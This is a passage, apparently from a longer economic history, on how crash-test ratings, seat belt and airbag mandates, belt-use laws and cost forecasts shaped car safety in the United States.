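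A firm can design for a test without making its cars safer on the road, so Kahane checked the test scores against real head-on collisions. Both cars in such a collision go through the same crash, so how carefully each person drove hardly affects the comparison. He calculated the expected deaths in each group of cars from the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes. In 125 collisions between a car with a good chest score and a car with a poor one, deaths relative to that expectation were 18.7 percent lower in the cars with good scores. Belted drivers of 1983–1986 models had a 20 percent lower risk of death in head-on collisions than those in 1979–1982 models.

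Kahane credits the ratings with this improvement because no major new rule on frontal crashes took effect in those years. The argument is mostly persuasive, but for part of the period carmakers expected a rule on airbags and automatic belts that would have used the same dummy measurements, and they may have done some of the redesign to prepare for it.

In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began its own crash tests. American insurers fund the Institute, and they gain from safer cars because they pay the claims. The first test sent a car at 40 mph into a barrier that overlapped 40 percent of its front, as in a typical head-on crash where one car strays partly out of its lane. In 2000 the Institute rated 24 percent of new vehicles "good" and 21 percent "poor". By 2007, 86 percent were good and none were poor.

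The best evidence that ratings can spread a feature comes from seat belt pretensioners and load limiters. Few buyers probably asked for them by name, but in NHTSA's barrier tests the two together cut the head-injury score by an average of 232 points. Their share of new cars rose from 11 percent in 1998 to 50 percent in 2001 and nearly 100 percent in 2006. The law may have contributed to the last part of that rise, because NHTSA began phasing in its own 35 mph test in September 2007.

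Side airbags show the same mixture of causes. Volvo made them standard on all its 1996 models, and NHTSA started to rate cars for side impacts soon afterwards. In 2003, the model year in which GM cut back, the Insurance Institute added a test that simulated a hit from a pickup truck or sport utility vehicle. Cars with airbags that protected the head did much better in it. In 2007 NHTSA announced a mandatory side-impact test against a pole, to be phased in starting with 2011 models. By that first year, 97 percent of new vehicles had side airbags, so most carmakers had clearly moved before they had to, but nobody can say how many would have done so if they hadn't expected a mandate.

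Europe's ratings body, Euro NCAP, used its stars more directly. From January 2009, a car needed stability control to earn five stars, according to SWOV. Two months later, the European Parliament voted to make stability control compulsory, so in Europe, too, it is hard to separate the effect of the rating from that of the coming law.

All these ratings tell buyers how well a car protects the people inside it. Euro NCAP also scored cars on how well they protect pedestrians, but those scores had much less effect. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) compared the new cars bought in each country in 2008. Sweden was among the top three countries for its share of cars with five stars for occupant protection, but second to last for pedestrian protection.

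## Seat belt mandates and the laws that made people wear them

Unlike a side airbag or a crumple zone, a seat belt protects people only if they fasten it. Federal law has required belts in every new American car since 1 January 1968. Eleven years later, only about one driver in nine wore one.

### Belts before the federal standard

The states acted first. In 1961 Wisconsin required lap belts for the two outer front seats of every new car sold there, and New York required anchorages, the mounting points where owners could attach belts bought elsewhere. About half the states had such laws by 1964. According to Kahane, over half of new cars had front lap belts by the 1962 model year. American makers fitted them to every new car by 1964 or 1965, and by 1967 they were also supplying belts for the outer rear seats.

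State laws can hardly explain the first part of that rise. In 1956 no more than 5 to 7 percent of buyers had bought belts. Six years later, when Wisconsin's law was about a year old, more than half of new cars had them. Kahane does not separate the belts that buyers ordered from those that makers or dealers fitted for other reasons, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from demand. Still, the growth does not fit well with the industry's conclusion that safety doesn't sell.

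The laws probably did more to spread belts from half of new cars to all of them. Once half the states required belts, a carmaker that wanted to leave them out elsewhere had to build and ship two versions of each model to save about $5 a belt.

The federal government first intervened in car safety through its own purchases, when Congress told the General Services Administration in 1964 to set safety standards for the cars it bought for the government. The standards applied to 1967 models and covered belt anchorages, padded dashboards, dual brake systems and steering columns that give way in a crash. The government bought only a small share of the country's cars, but General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors put the new steering column in every 1967 car they built in the United States or Canada. The companies had already been developing the column, so the standards may only have sped up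 its introduction.

### The 1966 Act and the first federal standards

In 1965 a Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on car safety, and that November Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety in their designs. GM hired private detectives to investigate Nader. Its president, James Roche, apologised to the subcommittee in March 1966, and the affair made the book famous.

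That September Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which requires the government to set standards for new vehicles to protect the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen. According to a notice from the Department of Transportation (1976), some of the Act's supporters had concluded that the market was not meeting the need for safer cars. William Coleman, the secretary who issued the notice, doubted that every car would have had belts if installation had depended on demand.

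Regulators proposed the first belt standards in December 1966 and made them final two months later. One required a lap belt at every seat of a passenger car, plus a shoulder belt at the outer front seats if a dummy in a lap belt could reach the frame above the windshield. Two others set requirements for the belts and their anchorages, starting from the Society of Automotive Engineers' recommendations. Every belt in a new car now had to meet minimum requirements, unlike the belts Consumers Union tested in 1956.

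The rule changed little for front lap belts, which nearly every new car already had. Extending it to light trucks in 1971 also made little immediate difference, because most trucks had lap belts by then. But hardly any American cars had shoulder belts before 1968, and most new cars got them that year.

### Why installation did not produce use

The first shoulder belts were separate straps, and only 15 to 25 percent of the people who buckled the lap belt also used the shoulder belt. From the 1974 model year, the law required a single three-point belt in front. People wore it at least as often as they had worn the lap belt alone, so everyone who buckled up now got the better protection. But most people still did not buckle up. Observers in 19 cities found 19 percent of drivers wearing belts in 1976 and 11 percent in 1979.

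A driver could easily get used to going without a seat belt. The Department of Transportation's calculations assumed about 100 million cars and 27,200 occupant deaths a year. If each car made 1,000 trips a year (an invented but reasonable figure), about one trip in 3.7 million ended in a death. Wearing the belt was a nuisance on every trip, and the risk was rarely apparent, even to people who had already paid for belts. NHTSA put the cost of front lap and shoulder belts at about $60 a car.

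The department estimated how many deaths a year those belts would prevent, once every car had them, at different rates of use.

| Share of people wearing belts | Deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|
| 20% (the expected rate) | 3,000 |
| 40% | 6,300 |
| 70% | 11,500 |
| 100% | 16,300 |

The figures are somewhat too high, because they assume that a lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death by about 60 percent, and NHTSA later lowered its estimate to between 40 and 50 percent. The first two rows also include a few people who wear only the lap belt. But the proportions are still roughly right. At the expected rate of use, Americans were getting less than a fifth of the protection that the belts they had bought could provide.

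### The ignition interlock

Regulators first tried to increase belt use by changing the car. From January 1972, cars with ordinary belts had to sound a warning if people in the outer front seats had not buckled their lap belts. From September 1973, new cars had to have an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until those people had fastened their belts. A dog or a heavy bag of shopping on the passenger seat could also trigger the interlock, so drivers sometimes had to fasten that seat's belt to start the car. Many owners unplugged the system or had a mechanic disconnect it.

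Congress banned the seat belt interlock requirement in October 1974, just under fourteen months after it took effect. Regulators replaced it with a reminder that lasted four to eight seconds. Congress also gave itself the power to reject any future requirement for restraints other than belts, which regulators had to submit to it first.

The interlock does seem to have made more people wear belts. Using its results as a guide, NHTSA estimated that voluntary use could reach 40 percent at most, about twice the rate it otherwise expected. The main objection was inconvenience, not price. The Department of Transportation concluded that convenience can be of "overwhelming importance" even when a device is reasonably inexpensive and plainly works. Drivers could ignore an unused belt, but they had to deal with the interlock on every trip, and it annoyed millions of voters.

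### Laws that required people to buckle up

Other countries had already required drivers to wear seat belts. Australia, the first to do so, had reached about 70 percent belt use in its cities by 1976, and Ontario's new law had raised use to about 60 percent. New York's law, the first in the United States, took effect on 1 December 1984. New Jersey, Illinois and Michigan followed, and by 1987 laws were in force in 29 states, including the ten largest. By 1995 every state but one had passed a belt law.

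| Year | Belt use in front seats |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 19% |
| 1979 | 11% |
| 1984 | 14% |
| 1987 | 42% |
| 1991 | 51% |
| 1994 | 58% |
| 2000 | 71% |
| 2004 | 80% |
| 2012 | 86% |
| 2025 | 91.3% |

The figures up to 1991 cover drivers in 19 cities, and the later ones come from a national sample of drivers and front passengers, so the change from 1991 to 1994 is approximate. The last figure is from NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). Seat belt use tripled between 1984 and 1987, far too quickly for new cars to be the cause. Later gains came more slowly, as police enforced the laws more strictly and campaigns such as "Click It or Ticket" publicized the enforcement.

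Primary enforcement laws let police stop a car because someone in it is unbelted, while secondary enforcement laws let them ticket for it only after stopping the car for another reason. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997 to estimate the effect of each type. Because states acted in different years, they could compare changes in states that had just passed a law with changes in states that had not. A secondary law raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and a primary law by about 22.

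Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the earlier study's results on deaths, extended the data to 2019, and found that primary laws reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 5 to 9 percent. For secondary laws, the older statistical method gives a reduction of just under 4 percent, but a newer one, which allows effects to vary between states and over time, gives a result too close to zero to distinguish from chance. When they measured the effect of upgrading from a secondary law to a primary one separately, they detected no further benefit. This fits poorly with Cohen and Einav's prediction that upgrades in 34 states would save 500 to 1,200 lives a year.

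The gap in belt use has since narrowed. In 2025, belt use was 91.9 percent in states with primary laws and 88.7 percent in other states, and the margins of error overlap. Wearing a belt may now be a habit that depends less on the threat of a ticket.

### How NHTSA counts the lives saved

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, 329,715 of them through seat belts. He starts with the people who died and calculates how many more would have died without each device. Suppose that 381 belted drivers died in head-on collisions in cars with airbags and yielding steering columns. Based on earlier studies of how much each device reduces the risk in such a crash, 510 drivers would have died without the airbags, 879 without the airbags or belts, and 1,000 if the cars had also had the old rigid steering columns. The three devices together saved 619 lives,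 369 of them through belts. Removing the devices in a different order would give the same total but could change how many lives are credited to each.

The method depends on knowing how well belts work, which is hard to measure because careful drivers are more likely to wear them. NHTSA therefore compares two people in the same car. In one set of fatal crashes where neither front occupant wore a belt, 16,503 drivers and 16,786 front passengers died, so their risks were almost equal. Where only the driver wore a belt, 288 drivers and 589 passengers died, which means the belt roughly halved the driver's risk. Combining all the possible comparisons shows that three-point belts in cars reduce the risk of death by 48 percent, compared with 27 percent for front lap belts.

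The data for that estimate stop in 1985 because, once states began to fine people for not wearing a belt, some unbelted survivors told the police they had worn one. The apparent effectiveness of belts jumped above 60 percent in 1986, and NHTSA has had to correct for the exaggeration ever since.

Kahane also divides the lives saved among car occupants into 340,451 from equipment that met a federal standard then in force and 44,957 from voluntary improvements. This split makes the standards look more decisive than they were, because it is based on what the law required at the time and doesn't estimate what makers would have done without it. For example, a front lap belt in a car built in December 1967 counts as voluntary, while the same belt in the same model built a month later counts towards the federal total.

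Safety technology of all kinds saved an estimated 4,800 lives in 1984 and 11,300 in 1988. Kahane attributes this jump, the only abrupt one in the whole period, to people who began to fasten belts that had been in their cars for years.

### Peltzman's objection

All these estimates assume that a belted driver would have had the same crashes without the belt. The economist Sam Peltzman challenged that assumption in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), arguing that drivers weigh danger against the time and pleasure they gain from driving fast. If a safety device makes a crash less harmful to the driver, some drivers will risk more crashes, and the resulting harm to pedestrians would be an externality of the device.

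Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American traffic deaths from 1947 to 1965, used it to project deaths up to 1972 as if the federal standards had never existed, and compared the projection with actual deaths. The standards did not appear to have lowered total deaths. *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, part of a 1982 study for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, summarises his claim as fewer occupant deaths but more pedestrian deaths, and notes that critics attacked the work on both empirical and theoretical grounds.

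Peltzman was trying to detect an effect that was still small. Kahane estimates that safety technology prevented only about 5 percent of potential occupant deaths in 1972, because most cars on the road were fairly old and few people wore belts. To detect that, Peltzman needed a projection from earlier years that was accurate to within a few percent, at a time when the large post-war generation was learning to drive. His test also covered steering columns, door locks and everything else in the early standards, so it provides little evidence about belts in particular.

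The belt laws offered a better test, and the first results were mixed. Several studies found that more pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists died after belt laws or where belt use was higher. Cohen and Einav suspected that some of these studies had reversed cause and effect, because people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous. A bad winter, for instance, could raise both belt use and deaths. They therefore looked only at changes in belt use caused by the laws, and found that greater use clearly reduced deaths among vehicle occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside the vehicle.

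They estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saves at most 136 lives a year, so a rise from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 a year, less than the federal government's estimate of 5,536. Riskier driving could explain part of that gap if it mainly harmed the drivers and their passengers, because a test on pedestrians would miss them. Anderson and colleagues also found no effect on people outside the car in their main results, though some versions that gave populous states more weight did show an increase. On this evidence, some drivers may take more risks when belted, but not nearly enough to cancel the benefit.

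People who still refuse to wear seat belts are a small, unusually high-risk group. In 2024, about 9 percent of front-seat occupants went unbelted in daytime, but they accounted for 40 percent of daytime front-seat deaths. If they crashed as often and as severely as everyone else, and belts cut the risk of death by 45 percent, they would account for about 15 percent of those deaths.

### Who pays for supply and who pays for use

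A safety device that depends on its user must be installed and then used, and the burden of each step falls on different people. Carmakers paid for seat belts at first and passed on what they could to buyers. The cost per car was low, and carmakers were installing front lap belts by 1965. Wearing a belt is a small inconvenience for drivers on every trip, and it took another four decades, with fines and campaigns, to raise use to 80 percent.

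A law requiring people to wear seat belts adds nothing to the cost of a car, and carmakers treated such laws differently from rules about equipment. In the 1980s they formed a coalition that campaigned for belt laws state by state. They had another reason to support these laws, because a July 1984 federal rule requiring passive restraints in new cars would lapse if enough states passed them.

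## The airbag from failed option to legal requirement

Carmakers campaigned for seat belt laws because they hoped to escape the rule requiring passive restraints, which protect people in a car without their having to do anything. The two main kinds are automatic belts and airbags. An automatic belt, usually anchored to the door, crosses the chest when the door closes. An airbag stays folded in the steering wheel or dashboard until sensors detect a severe frontal crash, then fills with gas within a few hundredths of a second. American regulators first proposed to require passive restraints in 1969. Airbags became compulsory in every new car 28 years later, after General Motors had failed to sell them, most of the industry had fought them and Chrysler had built an advertising campaign around them.

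### General Motors' airbag option

GM tried airbags in 1,000 Chevrolet Impalas in 1973, then offered them to the public as an option on its large Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs for the 1974 to 1976 model years. Abeles and colleagues report that GM tooled up to build more than 100,000 cars with airbags and at first expected to sell 300,000 or more. It built 10,321, according to *The Rough Road To Air Bags* in *Invention & Technology*.

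Dealers partly blamed the price, which was $225 to $315 according to Abeles and colleagues and $181 to $300 according to Invention & Technology. GM told Congress that it was selling the option well below cost. John DeLorean, a former GM executive working as a consultant, argued that the company's usual way of calculating costs would have given a price of about $100. Both statements could be true, because the fixed cost per car depends heavily on how many cars share it. For example, a hypothetical $30 million for tooling and development would add $100 per car across 300,000 cars but about $2,900 per car across 10,321.

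Price only partly explains the low sales. GM offered the airbags on its luxury models, and Mercedes later charged more, even after adjusting for inflation, for a driver's airbag alone. Many GM customers never had the chance to consider the price. A 1976 Wall Street Journal survey of car buyers and GM dealers found that many dealers knew little about airbags, rarely mentioned them and often talked interested customers out of them. Some buyers who wanted an airbag could not find a car that had one. Sales of about 10,000 therefore understate demand by an unknown amount.

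GM told a congressional subcommittee that it had promoted the option with a ten-minute film for dealers to show and a full-page newspaper advertisement in the 20 largest markets and in national publications. It had no figures on how many airbag cars its dealers kept in stock. *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, the 1982 study for Congress, reports that GM officials later acknowledged that poor promotion partly explained the weak demand. *Invention & Technology* calls the charge that GM discouraged sales "bizarre", given how much the company had spent on engineering. GM could still have lost interest after spending that money. Edward Cole, the GM president who had championed the airbag, left that post in 1974, while the option was still new.

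Buyers also had fears about the airbag. *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System Marketing* (1983), a study by the consultants Booz, Allen and Hamilton that supported NHTSA's later airbag work, drew on GM's documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. It concluded that a seller must first calm people's fears and doubts, which otherwise let them dismiss the airbag as not worth its cost. On this view, price and fear were largely the same obstacle, because someone who suspects that the bag will go off on a bumpy road, or fail to go off in a crash, will find even $100 too much. The study appeared seven years after the last of the cars, and dealers had an obvious reason to blame their customers, so it is better evidence that the fears existed than that they hurt sales more than the dealers' silence did.

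### Plans that grew and shrank with the rule

GM had once planned to build far more airbag cars. In 1970, the year of the first passive-restraint standard, it told regulators that it would offer airbags as an option and make them standard on all its cars by 1975. In 1973 it cut its planned output of airbag cars for 1974 and 1975 from 1 million to 150,000, blaming tooling problems and the government's handling of the standard. Half a year later a spokesperson said that even 150,000 was probably too high.

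Around 1979, with a new rule pending, GM, Ford and Chrysler told NHTSA they planned to offer automatic belts or airbags as options on several models. They had already failed to carry out several of these plans when the government repealed the rule in 1981. By 1982 GM had ended its airbag programme, calling the device economically infeasible.

According to *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, makers announced plans to offer airbags in response to a proposed rule and always scaled them back when the government delayed or changed it. At least one plan, however, came before any proposed rule. Ford and Eaton, an industrial supplier, decided in 1968 that airbags were feasible and planned to offer them on full-size 1971 models. The government's 1969 proposal was partly a response to Ford's enthusiasm. Ford lost confidence later that year because its tests went badly, while the threat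 of a rule was growing.

A firm that expects a mandate gains by learning early how to build the device. It may also announce a voluntary plan in the hope that regulators will decide they don't need a rule, which is the r in the adoption condition. Either way, the plan loses much of its purpose when the threat of a mandate recedes. Cost also mattered, mainly because it depended on volume. A firm could count on suppliers building millions of airbags only if it expected a rule that would make every rival need them too.

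### The rule from 1969 to 1983

Federal regulators proposed a passive-restraint standard in 1969 and adopted the first version in 1970, according to the history in the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). Abeles and colleagues date the first standard to 1984. In 1972 regulators required every new car after August 1975 to protect everyone in the front seat passively. For the two years before that, carmakers could fit belts with an ignition interlock instead, and most did. After Congress banned the interlock in 1974, regulators delayed the passive requirement by another year.

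In June 1976 William Coleman, the transportation secretary, reopened the question of requiring passive restraints. His notice listed five possible courses of action, one of which was to make every manufacturer offer passive restraints as an option on some models. His department's estimates suggest that this would have achieved little.

| Policy | Deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary belts only, at the expected rate of use | 3,000 |
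| Optional airbags, in 5% of cars | 3,400 |
| Optional airbags, in 10% of cars | 4,100 |
| Optional airbags, in 25% of cars | 5,400 |
| Front airbags in every car | 11,200 |

Coleman also asked whether the requirement would be fair to drivers who already wore their belts. They would gain little from an airbag but would have to pay for it, subsidizing drivers who didn't. That December he concluded that passive restraints were technically and economically feasible, but he suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it. He proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, dropped the demonstration within months and issued a new rule in 1977, which would have applied to large cars from the 1982 model year and to all cars by 1984.

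Adams left the choice of device to the manufacturers. Regulators assumed that 60 percent of new cars would have airbags and the rest automatic belts. By 1981 the manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. Andrew Lewis, the secretary in the new Reagan administration, had meanwhile reopened the rule because the car industry was in financial trouble. NHTSA concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save very few lives, and repealed it.

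State Farm and other insurers challenged the repeal, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court found it arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags instead, since the agency still accepted that airbags worked.

Five of the nine justices also thought NHTSA had dismissed the belts too quickly. An automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody detaches it again, so people's inertia should increase its use. The other four found the agency's reasoning on detachable belts adequate. The ruling sent the decision back to the regulators without ordering airbags.

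### Dole's rule and the automatic belt

Elizabeth Dole, the next transportation secretary, announced a new rule on 11 July 1984. Each manufacturer had to put passive restraints in 10 percent of its cars for the 1987 model year, 25 percent for 1988, 40 percent for 1989 and all of them from 1990. The rule would lapse if states with two thirds of the population passed adequate belt-use laws by April 1989. Too few did, so the rule stayed in force.

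Dole considered requiring airbags alone but decided against it. The Supreme Court later described her reasons in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Front-seat airbags were expected to add $320 to the price of a car, they could injure children who were out of position, and the public might turn against them as it had against the interlock. Allowing a mixture of devices would also provide evidence about which worked best.

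To encourage airbags, Dole let each car that had one count as one and a half cars during the phase-in. A firm selling 300,000 cars in the 1988 model year could therefore comply with 75,000 automatic-belt cars or 50,000 airbag cars. The extra credit would make up for airbags costing 50 percent more than belts, but NHTSA's 1976 estimates had put front airbags at $190 a car and automatic belts at $90, so belts were still the cheaper way to comply.

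Dole predicted that competition, fear of liability and pride in the product would keep manufacturers from simply choosing the cheapest device. Shares calculated from the sales counts in Abeles and colleagues show that manufacturers did choose it at first.

| Model year | Automatic belts | Driver's airbag | Passenger's airbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| 1988 | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| 1989 | 40% | 6% | 0% |
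| 1990 | 65% | 25% | under 1% |
| 1991 | 62% | 37% | 1% |
| 1992 | 46% | 49% | 5% |
| 1993 | 29% | 59% | 15% |
| 1994 | 11% | 81% | 56% |
| 1995 | 0% | 93% | 83% |
| 1997 | 0% | 99% | 99% |

Automatic belts had looked promising. Volkswagen sold 400,000 Rabbits with them between 1975 and early 1981, and those cars had about half as many deaths per year on the road as Rabbits with ordinary belts. But the belts came with an interlock, which regulators could no longer require, and with a luxury package that customers had chosen. Most American drivers found automatic belts awkward and intrusive. Many systems also had a separate lap belt that people had to buckle themselves, and some forgot because the shoulder strap had already closed around them.

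A performance standard usually has the advantage of letting firms choose the cheapest device. In this case the test measured the forces on a dummy, so it didn't account for people who detached their shoulder belt or forgot their lap belt. In August 1991 Jerry Curry, the head of NHTSA, acknowledged that, in light of later crash data, the government should have required airbags together with seat belts. Abeles and colleagues largely agree, and add that an airbag-only rule would have lowered costs sooner by guaranteeing high volumes.

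### Detroit's airbag race

Unpopular automatic belts made airbags easier to sell. Once every car needed a passive restraint, a firm that left out the airbag had to fit an automatic belt. In the adoption condition, v rose because buyers would pay something to avoid the belt, and c fell by the cost of the belt. Albert Slechter, Chrysler's director of federal government affairs, said the idea of an optional system loses its meaning when all cars must have passive restraints.

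Ford moved first in Detroit. It sold more than 5,000 airbag-equipped Tempos to the federal government, then offered the airbag to the public for as much as $815 alone or about $300 as part of an option package. Without advertising, it sold between 10,000 and 12,000 of these cars in the first year, about as many as GM had sold in three years.

In 1988 Chrysler announced that all its new cars would have driver's airbags by 1990. Its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had fought the airbag in the 1970s as president of Ford, but he now appeared in television commercials with people who had survived crashes in Chryslers. In another commercial, a stuntman threw a crash dummy out of a car, took its place and drove into a barrier at 21 mph. In March 1990 two Chrysler LeBarons collided head-on in Virginia at a combined 70 mph. Both drivers walked away, though one had not been wearing a seat belt, and Chrysler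 made a commercial about the crash. Because the airbags were standard equipment, Chrysler did not have to persuade customers to order them, as Ford had needed to do with seat belts in 1956.

Chrysler took a considerable financial risk by building over half a million more airbag cars in 1990 than in 1989. Abeles and colleagues estimate that this cost it more than $250 million, assuming $500 for each airbag, in a year when its profit was $68 million. The three Detroit companies said they would pass the cost on to buyers, and they raised their 1990 prices by an average of $805. Japanese makers, which put the cheaper automatic belts in nearly all their cars, raised theirs by $205. Buyers may not have paid all of Detroit's increase, because the average price of a new car, adjusted for inflation, fell that year.

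In the 1990 model year, a third of domestic cars and 6 percent of Japanese cars had airbags. Two years later Japanese cars were slightly ahead, at 54 percent to 49.5 percent. Some observers thought Detroit had chosen airbags partly to stand out from its Japanese competitors. If so, the advantage lasted about two years. GM had lagged behind Ford and Chrysler because its managers worried about the cost and doubted that buyers of its cheaper cars would pay for airbags.

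Demand was also changing. About a third of buyers ranked safety first in surveys from 1996 onwards, up from fewer than a tenth in the 1980s. Different pollsters ran the two sets of surveys, so the size of the change is uncertain. Airbag advertising probably helped create this interest as well as responding to it.

Liability did less than Dole had expected. After 1990 some injured people sued carmakers for leaving out airbags. One of them, Alexis Geier, had driven a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree. The Supreme Court ruled against her by five to four in 2000 because Dole's rule had deliberately given carmakers a choice of devices. Every federal appeals court that had considered the question since 1988 had also sided with the carmakers, although several state courts had not. The rule's flexibility thus weakened one of the pressures Dole was relying on to make carmakers choose airbags.

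### What the 1991 Act added

On 18 December 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act, a $155 billion transport bill that also required airbags. Manufacturers had to install them at both front seats, along with lap and shoulder belts, in 95 percent of the cars they built in the year beginning September 1996 and in every car after that. Light trucks followed a year later.

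Abeles and colleagues think the spread of airbags was virtually inevitable by then, and for the driver's side they are probably right. Nearly half of all 1992 models had a driver's airbag, and 93 percent of 1995 models did, two model years before the first deadline. The earlier rule was a major reason this spread began. The share of cars with a driver's airbag jumped from 6 to 25 percent in 1990, when Dole's requirement rose from 40 to 100 percent of cars.

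The evidence that the 1991 Act sped up adoption is stronger for passenger airbags than for driver airbags. Passenger airbags were in 1 percent of 1991 models and 83 percent of 1995 models. Competition might have produced much of that increase without the Act, but the increase had barely begun in 1991. The Act also prevented carmakers from dropping front airbags later. GM dropped standard anti-lock brakes from most of its models in 2003 to save money, but it could not legally do the same with front airbags.

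### Deaths caused by early airbags

An airbag must fill before the person behind it reaches the steering wheel or dashboard, so it comes out with great force. If someone sits too close, the bag hits them while it is still expanding. By April 2000 NHTSA had confirmed 158 deaths from airbags, according to FindLaw. Most of the victims were small women, children and infants in low-speed crashes, which they might well have survived without the airbag.

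Engineers had known for three decades that airbags could endanger children. In Ford's 1969 tests, child-size dummies with their faces near the bag suffered the equivalent of fatal injuries. Yet in 1982 *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt* judged that the feared harm to children was not a significant problem, citing the good record of the roughly 10,000 airbag cars then on the road.

That fleet was far too small to settle the question. Americans bought about 47 million cars with driver's airbags from the 1987 to 1997 model years, so 158 deaths come to roughly one for every 300,000 cars. Counting trucks and later models would make the rate lower still. Even at one in 300,000, a fleet of 10,000 cars would most likely have had no such deaths, and the risk was apparent only in the laboratory.

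Dole had cited the danger to children as one reason to introduce airbags gradually, and the deaths support her caution. Requiring airbags in every car in the 1980s would have put many more of the early designs on the road. But the gradual phase-in produced almost no experience with passenger airbags, which posed the greatest danger to a child in the front seat. Makers then increased the share of new cars fitted with them from 5 percent to 83 percent in three years.

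Between 1990 and 1998, manufacturers changed the bags' design, the inflators' pressure, and the number and placement of sensors. In 2000, NHTSA added tests and injury limits intended to make future airbags less dangerous, particularly to small women and young children.

NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 12,776 lives by August 2003, about 80 times the number of deaths caused by airbags that it had confirmed by 2000. The total was still far lower than NHTSA had forecast in 1977, when it expected passive restraints to prevent about 12,000 deaths every year. By 2003 only 55 percent of the cars and light trucks on American roads had airbags for both the driver and front passenger. Belt use had also risen to about 80 percent, so there were far fewer unbelted people for an airbag to save.

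## Compliance costs predicted before mandates and measured after them

NHTSA overestimated how many lives airbags would save, and carmakers overestimated how much they would cost. Abeles and colleagues collected more than 40 estimates of how much airbags would add to a car's price, all made between 1976 and 1982, while carmakers and regulators were fighting over the passive-restraint rule. In 1982 dollars, the carmakers' estimates averaged $579, and those of government, insurers and other groups averaged $266. Costs predicted before a rule takes effect, like these, are called ex ante costs, and those measured afterwards are called ex post costs.

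### Why the airbag estimates differed

The carmakers' estimates depended heavily on how many airbags they assumed they would make. The table gives some of them in 1982 dollars, alongside estimates from the Automobile Occupant Protection Association, a trade group for restraint suppliers.

| Cars with airbags per year | GM | Ford | Suppliers' group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1,144 | | $500 |
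| 200,000 | | $828 | |
| 400,000–500,000 | $581 | | $280 |
| 750,000–787,000 | $509 | $575 | |
| 2 million | | | $185 |
| Nearly all cars | $193 | $235 | |

When GM and Ford assumed that nearly every car would have airbags, their figures came within $50 of the suppliers' figure for 2 million cars. At a few hundred thousand cars a year, GM's figure was still about twice the suppliers', so production volume does not explain the whole gap.

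Carmakers could assume low airbag volumes because the rule also allowed automatic belts. If most cars got belts, the few airbags would be expensive, and their high price would be a reason to choose belts. Even so, GM's estimate for 400,000 cars with airbags assumed that only about one in nine of its cars would have them, based on its 1982 U.S. sales of about 3.5 million.

The markup from manufacturing cost to retail price also differed. In July 1979 a federal official circulated a memo titled "Outrageous Air Bag Costs", which a consumer group later released. According to the memo, GM expected to make an airbag system for $221 at 400,000 units a year and put the retail price at $581, or 2.6 times as much. Ford's markups were 2.7 to 2.8, while NHTSA normally used about 2. Yet GM had recently estimated a manufacturing cost of $96 and a price of $206 for 3.5 million units, a markup of 2.1. Without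 adjusting for inflation, the higher volume cut GM's estimated manufacturing cost by a factor of 2.3, and the lower markup cut the price by a further factor of 1.2.

Abeles and colleagues add that carmakers wrote off their investment over unusual periods. As an illustration, suppose tooling costs $60 million and a firm builds 400,000 airbag cars a year. If the firm recovers the money in one year, tooling adds $150 to the cost of each car, or $390 at retail after a markup of 2.6. If it recovers the money over five years, tooling adds $30 a car, or $78 at retail.

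Abeles and colleagues think that some carmakers chose such assumptions on purpose. But GM's high and low figures could both be honest estimates for different production volumes. A firm considering adding airbags by itself needs to know their cost at low volume, because many of its customers may refuse them, while a regulator considering requiring them in every car needs to know their cost at full volume.

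### What engineers found when they took airbags apart

In a teardown study, engineers take a device apart, weigh and price the materials in each piece, and estimate the labour and machine time needed to make it. They then add a markup for overheads, profit and the dealer's margin. This gives an estimated retail price, which can be compared with the forecasts above but is considerably higher than the unit cost. Abeles and colleagues report these results for a driver's airbag in three Fords, in 2002 dollars.

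| Car | Year of study | Assumed annual volume | Driver's airbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | 1988 | 25,000 | $1,233 |
| Tempo | 1988 | 350,000 | $390 |
| Crown Victoria | 1992 | 300,000 | $251 |
| Taurus | 2000 | 250,000 | $180 |

In the same dollars, the carmakers' forecasts averaged $1,032 and the other groups' averaged $474. Few forecasters specified whether they meant one airbag or two, but the carmakers' average was too high for either. The Taurus's driver and passenger airbags together cost $314 in 2000 dollars. The other groups' average was also too high for a Taurus, partly because it included some estimates for very small production volumes. NHTSA's lowest forecast, equal to $200 in 2002 dollars, would have covered a Taurus's driver airbag but not both airbags.

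The later airbags were also better. In 1990 most systems used three or four electromechanical crash sensors, but by 1998 half used a single electronic one. A representative of Takata, an airbag supplier, estimated that the cost of producing the bag, inflator and cover had fallen from over $200 to under $50 in 15 years.

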